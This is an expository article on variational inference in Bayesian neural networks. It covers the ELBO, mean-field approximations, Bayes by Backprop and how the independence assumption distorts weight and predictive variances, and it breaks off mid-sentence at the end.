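# Expressiveness and tractability in variational Bayesian neural networks

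## Bayesian neural networks and the variational approximation

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits the data. Bayesian training keeps every setting that is plausible given the data and averages their predictions, weighted by how plausible each setting is. The averaged prediction is confident where the plausible networks agree and uncertain where they disagree, as they often do far from any training example, so a user can treat high uncertainty as a warning. David MacKay and Radford Neal worked out the approach in the 1990s.

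Nobody can compute the exact posterior distribution over the weights of a network of useful size, so practitioners fit a simpler distribution to it. Variational inference does this by optimisation, with much the same software that trains ordinary networks. The simpler distribution usually treats each weight as independent of the others. Researchers have disagreed since the early 1990s about how much harm that assumption does and whether dropping it is practical in a large network.

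### Prior, likelihood and weight posterior

Write $w$ for the list of all a network's weights and biases, and $D$ for the training data, a set of inputs with their observed outputs. The modeller supplies two things. The prior $p(w)$ gives the plausibility of each setting of the weights before any data arrive; it is usually a Gaussian centred on zero, independent for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if the network had weights $w$. In regression it normally comes from assuming Gaussian noise around the network's output, which makes the negative log-likelihood a squared error. In classification it comes from the network's class probabilities and gives the usual cross-entropy loss. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the weight posterior:

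$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw .$$

Ordinary training with weight decay finds the $w$ at which the numerator is largest and stops there. A Bayesian prediction at a new input $x_*$ uses the whole distribution:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

This is the predictive distribution. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) likens it to an ensemble of uncountably many networks, with each network's prediction weighted by its posterior probability.

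Computing $p(D)$ requires integrating over all the weights at once. In a linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the exponent of the integrand is quadratic in $w$, so the integral has a closed form. With a hidden layer, the output multiplies second-layer weights by a nonlinear function of first-layer weights, so the exponent is no longer quadratic and no general formula exists. Numerical integration quickly becomes infeasible as the number of weights grows. Barber and Bishop, in *Ensemble Learning for Multi-Layer Networks*, used a network with 13 inputs, four hidden units and 60 weights. A grid with ten values per weight would need $10^{60}$ evaluations. Random draws from the prior are little better, because the posterior is vanishingly small except in narrow regions whose locations are not known in advance. Even if $p(D)$ were known, the predictive average would require a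 second integral over the same space.

The posterior also has many separate peaks, or modes. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. If the prior treats the units alike, every peak therefore has a copy for each relabelling of the units. The four-unit network has 24 relabellings. Because its activation function is odd, flipping the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, which raises the count to 384. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits. There can also be peaks that correspond to different functions. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still describe the posterior as intractable for all but the simplest networks.

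### From the KL divergence to the ELBO

Variational inference begins by choosing a variational family, a set of distributions $q(w \mid \theta)$ that are easy to store and sample, indexed by adjustable parameters $\theta$. It then looks for the member closest to the weight posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

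which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The divergence is not symmetric, and the order matters here. The average runs over $q$, so the divergence is large when $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, and it is fairly small when $q$ merely misses part of the posterior. A simple $q$ fitted this way therefore tends to settle inside one region of the posterior, and often comes out too narrow.

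The divergence to the posterior contains the unknown $p(D)$, but in a harmless place. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w) + \log p(D)\big].$$

The first two terms make up the divergence from $q$ to the prior. The last is a constant, because $p(D)$ depends on neither $w$ nor $\theta$. Rearranged, this becomes

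$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p(w)]}_{\text{ELBO}} \; + \; \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first part is at most $\log p(D)$ and is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence to the posterior by the same amount. Maximising the ELBO needs only the prior, the likelihood and $q$, all of which are available.

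The two terms of the ELBO oppose each other. The expected log-likelihood is high when networks drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the KL term is low when $q$ stays near the prior. The ELBO also equals $\log p(D)$ minus the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior, so the difference between two approximations' ELBOs is exactly how much closer one is to the posterior than the other. But because $\log p(D)$ is unknown, we cannot use the ELBO to determine how far either approximation is from the posterior.

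Barber and Bishop compared three Gaussian approximations to the posterior of a two-parameter regression, a problem small enough to compute each approximation's divergence from the posterior. Laplace's method, which centres a Gaussian on the posterior's peak and takes its covariance from the curvature there, had a divergence of 41. A variational Gaussian with independent parameters reached 4.6, and one with a free correlation reached 3.9. Most of the improvement came from fitting the distribution as a whole, and little from the correlation. However, the example is weak evidence about networks because two parameters have only one correlation.

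### The mean-field family

The usual variational family for networks is the mean-field family, in which every weight has its own Gaussian and all weights are independent:

$$q(w \mid \theta) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i ;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2).$$

Against a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, its KL term is a sum over single weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p(w)] = \sum_i \left( \log \frac{s}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - s^2}{2 s^2} \right).$$

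When $s = 1$, a weight whose Gaussian equals the prior adds nothing to the KL term. Reducing its standard deviation to 0.1 while leaving the mean at zero adds 1.8 nats, and moving the mean to 1 as well adds another 0.5. Maximising the ELBO favours such changes only if they raise the expected log-likelihood by at least as many nats.

### One training step of Bayes by Backprop

The expected log-likelihood has no closed form in a deep network, so training has to estimate it from random draws of the weights. Training also needs gradients with respect to the means and variances, but a randomly drawn weight is not obviously a differentiable function of either. Blundell and colleagues' method, Bayes by Backprop, solves this by drawing random noise first and then computing the weight from the noise, mean and standard deviation. To keep each standard deviation positive, the method stores an unconstrained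 number $\rho$ and sets $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$. One training step runs as follows.

  1. Draw a noise value $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
  2. Form the weights $w = \mu + \sigma \epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ held fixed, $w$ is a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\rho$.
  3. Run the network with these weights and compute $f = \log q(w \mid \theta) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w)$. The first two terms are a one-sample estimate of the KL term, and the third is the ordinary training loss.
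  4. Backpropagate to get $\partial f / \partial w$. The gradient for the mean is $\partial f/\partial w + \partial f/\partial \mu$. The gradient for $\rho$ is $\partial f/\partial w \cdot \epsilon / (1 + e^{-\rho}) + \partial f/\partial \rho$.
  5. Subtract a small multiple of each gradient from $\mu$ and from $\rho$.

In an example update of a single weight, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.1, the prior is a standard Gaussian, and the noise draw is −1.2, so the network runs with the weight at 0.38. The training loss has slope 3 at that point. The prior adds 0.38 and the contributions of $\log q$ to the mean's gradient cancel, so the gradient for the mean is 3.38. For the standard deviation, multiplying 3.38 by the noise gives −4.06, and $\log q$ contributes $-1/\sigma = -10$, for a total of −14.06. At a learning rate of 0.01, the mean falls to 0.466, and the standard deviation,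 after the conversion through $\rho$, rises from 0.100 to about 0.101.

The −10 does not depend on the data, and it widens the distribution at every step. The product of slope and noise counteracts it. In a valley of the loss, the slope is positive when the noise has moved the weight to the right of the minimum and negative when it has moved it to the left, so the product is positive on average, and larger in a sharper valley. With this prior, the two effects balance at $\sigma^2 = 1/(1+h)$, where $h$ is the average curvature of the training loss along that one weight. The distribution therefore becomes narrow for weights to which the loss is sensitive and stays close to the width of the prior for the rest.

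Training uses small batches, but the KL term applies to the whole data set, so it has to be divided among them. The simplest way is to give each of $M$ batches $1/M$ of the term. Blundell and colleagues preferred to give each batch half the weight of the one before, so that the first batch in a pass gets slightly more than half the KL term and the loss on the last ones is almost entirely data fit. They also compared the sampled KL with the closed form, where one existed, and found no advantage either way. The sampled version also allows priors for which the KL has no closed form, including the one that worked best for them, a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian.

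To predict, one draws several sets of weights from the fitted $q$, runs the network with each and averages the outputs. Storage only doubles, from one number per weight in an ordinary network to two, but computation is a bigger burden. Gillis and Trappenberg note significant overhead in both training and prediction. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) warns that noise in the loss can multiply the number of training passes several times and that the basic method fails to converge on large models.

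### How independence became the standard assumption

MacKay's 1992 method trained a network to one good setting of the weights, then built a Gaussian around that point with a correlation for every pair of weights. MacKay considered the diagonal version, which drops the correlations, and called it "no good because of the strong posterior correlations in the parameters". *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) traces the common belief that independent weights are a severe restriction back to that remark.

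A year later, Hinton and van Camp introduced the first variational scheme for networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. It used independent weights, and they derived it from data compression. A sender transmits the training outputs to a receiver who already has the inputs by sending the network's weights and then its errors. A weight that needs to be only roughly right takes few bits, so adding noise to the weights reduces the bits needed to send them but increases the bits needed for the errors. Under their scheme, the total message length is the KL term plus the expected error, which is the ELBO with its sign reversed.

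Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a chemistry problem, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements, with 105 training cases and a network of 521 weights. The squared error on the test cases was 0.286 times the error from always guessing their mean. The ratio was 0.967 for the same network without noise or penalty, and 0.317 with carefully tuned ordinary weight decay. When the full penalty was applied from the start, the weights quickly became equal and the network predicted using only the output bias. Hinton and van Camp avoided this by starting the penalty at a twentieth of its full size and raising it in stages. They reported, as a "serious embarrassment", that the useless solution had a lower total loss than the one they reached this way.

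MacKay had shown Hinton and van Camp that the covariances between weights were significant around a network trained in the ordinary way. They argued that his observation concerns a Gaussian constructed after training. When the optimiser adjusts the Gaussian itself, correlated noise is a disadvantage, because an independent Gaussian overstates the information in weights whose noise is correlated. Many settings of a network's weights fit about equally well, and training can move to one around which independent noise does little damage. Hinton and van Camp offered this as a conjecture, which they were still running simulations to check when they published, and said it was unclear how much harm it did to leave out the covariances.

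Barber and Bishop restored the correlations between weights at the end of 1997. For a network with one hidden layer and a suitable activation function, they reduced the ELBO of a full-covariance Gaussian to formulas plus a one-dimensional numerical integral. The covariance of $k$ weights has $k(k+1)/2$ entries, so they also proposed a more compact form, a diagonal matrix plus $s$ outer products of vectors, which needs only $k(s+1)$ numbers and can still capture the strongest correlations. For their 60-weight network with $s = 1$, this is 120 numbers instead of 1,830. On the Boston Housing data, with 128 training examples, the mean squared test error was 0.22 for this form, 0.28 for independent weights and 0.33 for Laplace's method. Including correlations helped in this case, but the result comes from one small network on one data set, and Barber and Bishop described it as preliminary.

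In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves observed that these methods had gone eighteen years without widespread use. He attributed this to the integrals, which are laborious for the simplest architectures and unavailable for most others. Graves sampled the weights instead of computing exact integrals, which made the method more general but meant returning to independent Gaussians. The method trained a recurrent speech-recognition network with 139,536 weights, far more than any network in the earlier work, and achieved a phoneme error rate of 23.8 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for ordinary maximum-likelihood training. Graves approximated the gradient for the variances by using squared first derivatives in place of second derivatives. Four years later, Bayes by Backprop removed the resulting bias but kept the independent weights.

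### What one layer's correlations would take to store

Researchers use the mean-field family mostly because it needs far less memory than a full-covariance Gaussian. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 units has a million weights. The mean-field family needs a million means and a million variances, which take 8 megabytes at 32 bits per number. Farquhar and colleagues count $K^2(K^2+1)/2$ covariance entries for a full-covariance Gaussian over a layer of $K \times K$ weights. For $K = 1{,}000$, that is about $5 \times 10^{11}$ numbers, or 2 terabytes.

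The number of covariance entries grows with the fourth power of the layer's width, so a layer twice as wide needs 32 terabytes. Those entries cover only correlations within one layer, and including correlations across ten layers of the original width would take about 200 terabytes. Even Graves's network, tiny by later standards, would have required 39 gigabytes. Sampling also takes longer. Drawing one sample from the original layer's full-covariance Gaussian takes about half a trillion multiplications, compared with a million for independent weights.

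### Weight space and function space

A posterior over a network's weights also defines a distribution over the functions the network computes, which matters more to users because they work with the outputs, not the weights. A distribution that looks reasonable over weights can be unreasonable over functions. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using the prior. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, independent standard Gaussian priors on the weights produce outputs with a standard deviation of around 1,000, far too large for data scaled to lie near 1.

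Errors in approximating the weight posterior do not always affect the distribution over functions. Consider a network with a single hidden unit, $f(x) = v \max(0, u x)$, and data that fix the slope $uv$ at about 1. The settings $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0.5)$ and $(4, 0.25)$ of $(u, v)$ all give the same function, and the weight posterior is a curved ridge that runs through them. An independent Gaussian can cover only a short stretch of the ridge. This is a serious error in weight space but causes no error in function space, because the rest of the ridge represents the same functions. The Gaussian's width across the ridge does affect the functions. If $u$ and $v$ vary independently around 1 with standard deviation 0.3, the slope has a standard deviation of more than 0.4, however precisely the data fix it. The independent Gaussian therefore has to be narrow in both weights to fit the data.

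Practitioners nevertheless define variational families in weight space, where it is easy to sample and to compute the KL term. Foong and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a good approximation. The first is expressiveness, meaning the family must contain a distribution whose predictions resemble those of the exact posterior. The second is selection, meaning the method must pick such a distribution from the family.

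The distinction matters because the remedies differ. No optimiser and no amount of training will find a good distribution in a family that has none. If the family has one and maximising the ELBO passes it over, a better objective or training procedure may be enough. Passing it over is a real possibility, since the ELBO measures closeness in weight space. Going from weights to functions can only shrink a KL divergence, never increase it, so a close fit in weight space guarantees a close fit in function space. When no close fit in weight space is available, which is the normal situation for a mean-field Gaussian, the guarantee is empty, and the member with the highest ELBO need not be the one with the best predictions. Hinton and van Camp's embarrassment looks like an early case: their family contained a distribution with a relative error of 0.286, and their objective gave a better score to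 one with an error of about 1. (They were measuring error on test data, which is not the same as distance from the exact predictions, and they were fitting the prior too.)

### The argument for a trade-off

The case that variational inference forces a choice between model size and a flexible posterior rests on four premises.

  1. Nobody can compute the exact weight posterior of a deep network.
  2. Variational families that are cheap enough to fit leave out dependence between weights and separate modes.
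  3. What they leave out changes the predictions.
  4. Families that keep it cost too much for large networks.

If all four hold, a fixed budget allows either a larger model or a richer posterior. The 8 megabytes that store a mean-field Gaussian for the layer of 1,000 by 1,000 units would store a full-covariance Gaussian for only about 2,000 weights, roughly the number in a layer of 44 by 44 units. The 2 terabytes needed for the larger layer's full covariance matrix would store means and variances for 250 billion independent weights.

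The first premise is the least contested, and its main exception is a limiting case. With suitably scaled priors, a regression network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers widen, and the posterior of a Gaussian process can be computed. Foong and colleagues judge approximations in small networks against that limit and against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally intensive sampling method.

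The second premise is true of the mean-field family by definition, and the part about modes is true of any single Gaussian, with or without correlations. However, missing a mode matters only if it computes a different function from the modes that are covered. The 384 copies of each mode in Barber and Bishop's network compute identical functions, so an approximation that covers one copy predicts exactly as well as one that covers them all. "Cheap enough" also has no fixed threshold. Barber and Bishop's diagonal-plus-factors covariance needs storage proportional to the number of weights and still keeps some dependence between them. This also weakens the fourth premise, because the terabytes needed to store a full covariance for large layers do not by themselves rule out covariances that keep only some of the dependence.

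Most of the dispute is about the third premise. MacKay assumes it in his objection, and Barber and Bishop's housing result supports it for a network of four hidden units. Farquhar and colleagues deny that it holds for large, deep networks. They argue that a flexible predictive distribution can come from either a complicated weight distribution in a simple network or a simple weight distribution in a complicated one, because successive layers of independent weights produce outputs with rich dependence. If they are right, spending more on a larger model restores the flexibility lost by making the weights independent, and the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability is much smaller.

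## What assuming independent weights does in a linear model

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the third premise can be checked by calculation. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the weight posterior is also Gaussian, and its best mean-field approximation has a formula. The approximation is not needed in this setting, but it is worth studying because the posterior has a single peak and the optimisation is exact, so any error must come from the independence assumption.

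In a linear model, variational inference underestimates the variance of the weights, in line with the usual rule, but it often does not underestimate the variance of the predictions.

### The best independent Gaussian

Let the exact posterior over $P$ weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The inverse of the covariance, $\Lambda = \Sigma^{-1}$, is the precision matrix. For a mean-field Gaussian with means $m$ and variances $s_1, \dots, s_P$, the KL divergence to the posterior is

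$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(m-\mu)^\top \Lambda\, (m-\mu) + \sum_i \big(\Lambda_{ii}\, s_i - \log s_i\big)\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

The means appear only in the first term, which is zero at $m = \mu$ and positive everywhere else. Each variance appears only in $\Lambda_{ii} s_i - \log s_i$, whose slope is zero at its minimum, $s_i = 1/\Lambda_{ii}$. The best mean-field Gaussian therefore keeps the exact mean and sets each variance to the inverse of the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix. Margossian and Saul (2023) give this proof in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* and credit Turner and Sahani (2011) with stating the result earlier.

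The quantity $1/\Lambda_{ii}$ is the variance a weight would have if all the other weights were known. The weight's posterior variance, $\Sigma_{ii}$, is usually larger, because a weight can move further when the others are free to compensate. For Gaussian posteriors, Margossian and Saul prove that the mean-field variance never exceeds the exact variance for any weight, and is smaller for at least one whenever the weights are correlated. They prove the same for entropy, a measure of the distribution's overall spread. On the non-Gaussian posteriors they tried, some mean-field variances were too large, though they were still too small on average.

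### An output that averages its weights

*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) studies a model whose output is the average of $K$ weights, plus noise. In an example with ten observations and noise variance 1, each weight has a prior with mean zero and variance $K$. Their average has variance $K \times K / K^2 = 1$, so the prior over the output is the same for every $K$. Extra weights don't change what the model can represent, so a good approximation should give the same predictions with a thousand weights as with one.

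Under the exact posterior, the output has variance $1/11$ and standard deviation 0.30 whatever the value of $K$. The prior contributes a precision of 1 to the output and each of the 10 observations adds another 1, for a total of 11.

For the mean-field fit we need the precision matrix of the weights. With $J$ for the matrix whose entries are all 1,

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{K} I + \frac{10}{K^2} J, \qquad \Lambda_{ii} = \frac{K+10}{K^2}, \qquad s_i = \frac{K^2}{K+10}.$$

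The average of $K$ independent weights has variance $s_i/K = K/(K+10)$. This equals the correct value, $1/11$, when $K = 1$, but approaches the prior variance, 1, as $K$ grows. Inverting $\Lambda$ gives the exact covariance, $\Sigma = K I - \tfrac{10}{11} J$, so the exact variance of each weight is $K - 10/11$.

| Weights $K$ | Variance of each weight, exact | Variance of each weight, mean-field | Output standard deviation, exact | Output standard deviation, mean-field |
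|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 5.00 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 99.1 | 90.9 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 999.1 | 990.1 | 0.30 | 0.995 |

With ten weights, the mean-field fit gives each weight too little variance and the output too much. The observations determine the average of the weights fairly well, but not how the individual weights differ from it. In the exact posterior, each weight therefore varies almost as widely as under the prior, but when one is high the others tend to be low, which keeps the average steady. Independent weights cannot compensate for each other, so their average can only become less variable if the weights themselves do. But reducing their variance makes the approximation too narrow in the nine directions that leave the average unchanged, where the posterior is still as wide as the prior. The variance of 5 is the compromise that minimizes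 the KL divergence.

The correlations responsible for this are small. The correlation between any two weights is −0.1 when $K = 10$ and about −0.0009 when $K = 1{,}000$. But the larger model has 499,500 pairs of weights, and together their correlations remove 91 per cent of the variance that the output would otherwise have. The mean-field fit for 1,000 weights gets each weight's variance within 1 per cent of the truth, so checking the weights one at a time would reveal almost nothing wrong. *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) proves that mean-field inference recovers the variances of individual weights, on average, when the interactions between them are weak enough in total. The averaging model with many weights meets this condition, yet mean-field inference still makes its predictive variance eleven times too large.

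With $n$ observations, the mean-field variance of the output is $K/(K+n)$ and the exact variance is $1/(1+n)$. When $n$ is much larger than $K$, the mean-field output no longer resembles the prior, but its variance is still about $K$ times too large. With ten weights and 1,000 observations, the standard deviation is 0.10 under the mean-field approximation and 0.03 under the exact posterior, a difference that may not matter in practice.

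Minimising a different divergence would not fix the predictions either. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that when the exact distribution has correlations, an approximation with independent components can match at most one of the variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, and the determinant of the covariance, which measures overall volume. The usual KL divergence matches the precisions. The KL divergence with its arguments swapped matches the variances, and certain divergences between the two match the determinant. In the averaging model with ten weights, matching the determinant gives a variance of 7.9 per weight and an output standard deviation of 0.89. Matching the variances exactly, at 9.09, raises the output's standard deviation to 0.95, so the predictions get worse even though the uncertainty about each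 weight is more accurate.

The error depends on the choice of coordinates. If we described the same model by the average of the weights and nine contrasts between them, orthogonal to the average and to each other, these ten quantities would be independent in the posterior and the mean-field fit would be exact. In a network, however, the coordinates are the individual weights, and the data rarely constrain them separately.

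### Where the predictive variance is too large

The averaging model has only one input. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to Bayesian linear regression with any set of training inputs. The exact posterior and the mean-field fit have the same mean, so their predictions can differ only in variance. The predictive variance at an input $x$, leaving out the noise, is $x^\top \Sigma x$ under the exact posterior and $x^\top S x$ under the mean-field fit, where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of the variances $s_i$.

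Their main tool is a lemma about averages. A Gaussian posterior has $P$ perpendicular axes $v_1, \dots, v_P$ with variances $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_P$ along them, and these axes generally do not line up with the individual weights. Let $a_{iq}$ be the square of the $i$-th component of $v_q$. For each weight, these numbers add up to 1. Then

$$\Sigma_{ii} = \sum_q a_{iq}\, \delta_q, \qquad \frac{1}{s_i} = \sum_q \frac{a_{iq}}{\delta_q}.$$

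The exact variance of a weight is an arithmetic mean of the posterior variances along the principal axes, and its mean-field variance is a harmonic mean of the same variances in the same proportions. In the averaging model with ten weights, the posterior variance is 0.91 along the direction in which all the weights move together and 10 along each of the other nine axes. Each weight therefore has an exact variance of 9.09 and a mean-field variance of 5.

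A harmonic mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so the mean-field fit never overestimates a weight's variance. A harmonic mean is also never smaller than the smallest value averaged, so every mean-field variance is at least as large as the posterior's variance along its narrowest axis. The mean-field fit therefore cannot underestimate the predictive variance for an input along that axis. If every weight has the same prior variance, the narrowest axis is the direction in which the training inputs vary most (their first principal component), because the data constrain the weights most in that direction.

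Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance along each axis, averaged across the axes, is always 1. With ten averaged weights, the ratio is 5.5 along the direction the data inform and 0.5 along each of the other nine, for a total of 10. An approximation that is slightly too narrow in very many directions can therefore be far too wide in a few.

Their main theorem concerns the average over the training inputs. Suppose every weight has prior variance $\tau^2$, the noise variance is $\sigma^2$ and the $N$ training inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$. The precision matrix is then $\Lambda = I/\tau^2 + X^\top X/\sigma^2$. The trace of $\Lambda\Sigma$ is $P$ because the product is the identity matrix, and the trace of $\Lambda S$ is also $P$ because each $s_i$ is $1/\Lambda_{ii}$. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

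$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \big(x_n^\top S x_n - x_n^\top \Sigma x_n\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N \tau^2} \sum_i \big(\Sigma_{ii} - s_i\big).$$

The left side is the average excess in predictive variance at the training inputs, and the right side is proportional to the total shortfall in the variances of the weights. The shortfall is never negative, so on average the mean-field fit is underconfident on inputs like those it was trained on. With ten averaged weights, the shortfall is $10 \times 4.09 = 40.9$. Multiplying it by $1/(10 \times 10)$ gives 0.41, the difference between the output variances of 0.50 and 0.09.

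The usual rule does hold for predictions when test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. The average predictive variance is then the sum of the weight variances. With ten weights, this sum is 50 for the mean-field fit and 90.9 for the exact posterior. Such inputs are unusual in practice because test data tend to resemble the training data. The theorem is about an average, so the predictive variance can still be too small at particular training inputs. It also assumes the same prior variance for every weight.

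Odgers and colleagues study an extreme case of this effect, in which all training inputs lie on the line where every coordinate is equal. They prove that the predictive variance of the mean-field fit returns to its prior value as the number of weights grows. Their proof holds the posterior variance along the line fixed, which requires the inputs to stay bounded in length as coordinates are added. The averaging model satisfies this condition once its weights are rescaled to have prior variance 1. If each coordinate instead keeps its size, the inputs get longer and the fit stays narrower than the prior, but its variance along the line still exceeds the exact value by a growing factor.

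Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, found the same return to the prior in a different linear model, a weighted sum of fixed random cosine functions of the input that approximates a Gaussian process. They used a single variance for all $D$ weights. With a prior variance of 1, the ELBO is highest when that variance equals $D/(D+c)$, where $c$ depends on the data and barely changes with $D$, which is the same form as the averaging model's $K/(K+10)$. They also fitted 1,024 cosines to 20 noisy observations of a sine wave while learning the model's noise and smoothness settings, and the distribution that maximised the ELBO was too uncertain even close to the data.

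### Cold posteriors for familiar inputs, warm ones for unfamiliar inputs

An obvious correction for excess predictive variance is to shrink it with a cold posterior, which is the whole posterior, prior included, raised to the power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1. A warm posterior has $T$ above 1. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the covariance by $T$ and leaves the mean alone, and the best mean-field fit changes in the same way. Likelihood tempering, which raises only the likelihood to a power, would also move the mean. Practitioners had already noticed that cold posteriors often improve the predictions of Bayesian networks, and Odgers and colleagues offer the excess variance of mean-field fits as one explanation among several. This explanation does not require the prior or the likelihood to be wrong.

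In the averaging model with ten weights, $T = 0.18$ makes the output's distribution exactly right. The data provide no information about the difference between two of the weights, so the exact variance of that difference is 20, the same as under the prior. The mean-field fit gives a variance of 10. A prediction that depends on this difference would therefore need $T = 2$, and cooling to 0.18 would reduce the variance to 1.8. No single temperature corrects both predictions, and the one that corrects the prediction for the familiar input makes the overconfidence on the unfamiliar input much worse.

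Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments comparing models with 2 and 1,024 weights, trained on inputs along a single line, with results averaged over 10,000 repetitions. On test inputs along the line, cooling helped a little with 2 weights and a great deal with 1,024. Without cooling, the larger model did far worse than using the single most probable setting of its weights. On test inputs at right angles to the line, the smaller model did better when warmed, while the larger model needed no adjustment because its variance in those directions was already almost correct.

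They then tested several standard regression data sets, using 500 fixed bump-shaped functions of the inputs so that they could still compute the exact posterior. To create unfamiliar test data, they sorted each data set by one feature and held out part of the range. On ordinary test data, the mean-field predictions were closest to the exact ones at a temperature below 1, for every data set and every measure of distance they tried. On the held-out range, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1. These comparisons measure closeness to the exact posterior's predictions, which is the relevant test of an approximation. They do not show that lowering the temperature would bring the predictions closer to the truth if the model itself were wrong.

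### The invariance gap

The mean-field family contains a distribution that predicts perfectly in the averaging model. It has the exact mean and gives each weight a variance of $K/11$, so the average of the weights has the correct variance, $1/11$. Cooling the mean-field fit to the right temperature produces this same distribution. The family is therefore expressive enough here, but maximising the ELBO selects a different member of it. The table gives the KL divergence, in nats, from three Gaussians with independent weights to the exact posterior, each with the exact mean.

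| Independent Gaussian | Output standard deviation | $K = 10$ | $K = 100$ | $K = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ELBO | 0.71 to 0.995 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Exact predictions | 0.30 | 6.7 | 73.7 | 743.7 |
| Prior variances | 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The distribution with exact predictions gets further from the posterior with every added weight, while the one with the prior's variances stays at the same distance. With seven or more weights, the latter has the higher ELBO, even though its variances don't depend on the data.

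Kurle and colleagues trace this to invariances, which are changes to the weights that leave the output as it was. In the averaging model, the weights can move in $K-1$ independent directions without changing their average. The exact posterior is as wide as the prior in all of them, and a mean-field distribution that is narrow enough to predict well is narrow in all of them too. For comparison, they construct a second approximation by spreading the first one's account of the data evenly over every such movement and then multiplying by the prior. The two approximations make identical predictions and have the same expected log-likelihood. But the mean-field one has a larger KL term, so its ELBO is lower, and Kurle and colleagues call the difference the invariance gap. In the averaging model it equals

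$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left(\log \varphi + \frac{1}{\varphi} - 1\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior variance of a weight divided by its variance in the mean-field approximation. The gap is zero only at $\varphi = 1$, when the approximation has returned to the prior's variances. Exact predictions require $\varphi = 11$, which costs 0.74 nats for each of the $K-1$ directions and improves no prediction. At the ELBO's maximum, the gap is 0.87 nats with ten weights and only 0.02 with a thousand, because by then the fit has almost stopped using the data to narrow the weights.

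The data also limit how large a KL term can be worthwhile, because fitting a finite set of noisy observations can improve the expected log-likelihood only by a limited amount. If all ten observations equal 1, the bound that Kurle and colleagues use is 10 nats, regardless of the number of weights. The KL term of the distribution with exact predictions exceeds this bound at 13 weights.

If the objective left out the invariance gap, the independent Gaussian with exact predictions would maximize it. This correction is easy for the averaging model because the gap has a formula. Kurle and colleagues found no efficient way to compute the gap for a network with several layers, and their paper contains no network experiments.

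### From linear models to networks

Networks have the same kind of free directions. A hidden unit's value depends on a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so its incoming weights can move at right angles to those activations without changing that value. With ten training examples, a first-layer unit with 1,000 incoming weights has at least 990 directions in which its weights can move without affecting any training output. In later layers the activations depend on random weights, so the free directions differ from one draw of the network to the next, which is one reason the gap is hard to compute.

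Reordering the hidden units is another invariance, and it adds its own gap. Kurle and colleagues show that this gap ranges from zero, when the approximation equals the prior, to the logarithm of the number of orderings, when the reordered copies of the approximation do not overlap. The upper limit is 3.2 nats for four hidden units and about 5,900 nats for a layer of 1,000. Covering only one of the equivalent peaks does not harm the predictions, but it lowers the ELBO relative to a distribution that covers them all.

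Odgers and colleagues provide some early evidence from networks. They trained two mean-field networks on data from a sine curve, one with layers of 16 units and the other with layers of 512. Both networks' mean predictions fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network was much less certain in the region where it had data. The linear theory predicts this, though they had no exact posterior for either network to show how much uncertainty was correct.

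Linear models cannot reproduce one kind of failure, because their mean is never lost. For a linear model with independent weights, the expected squared error on an example is

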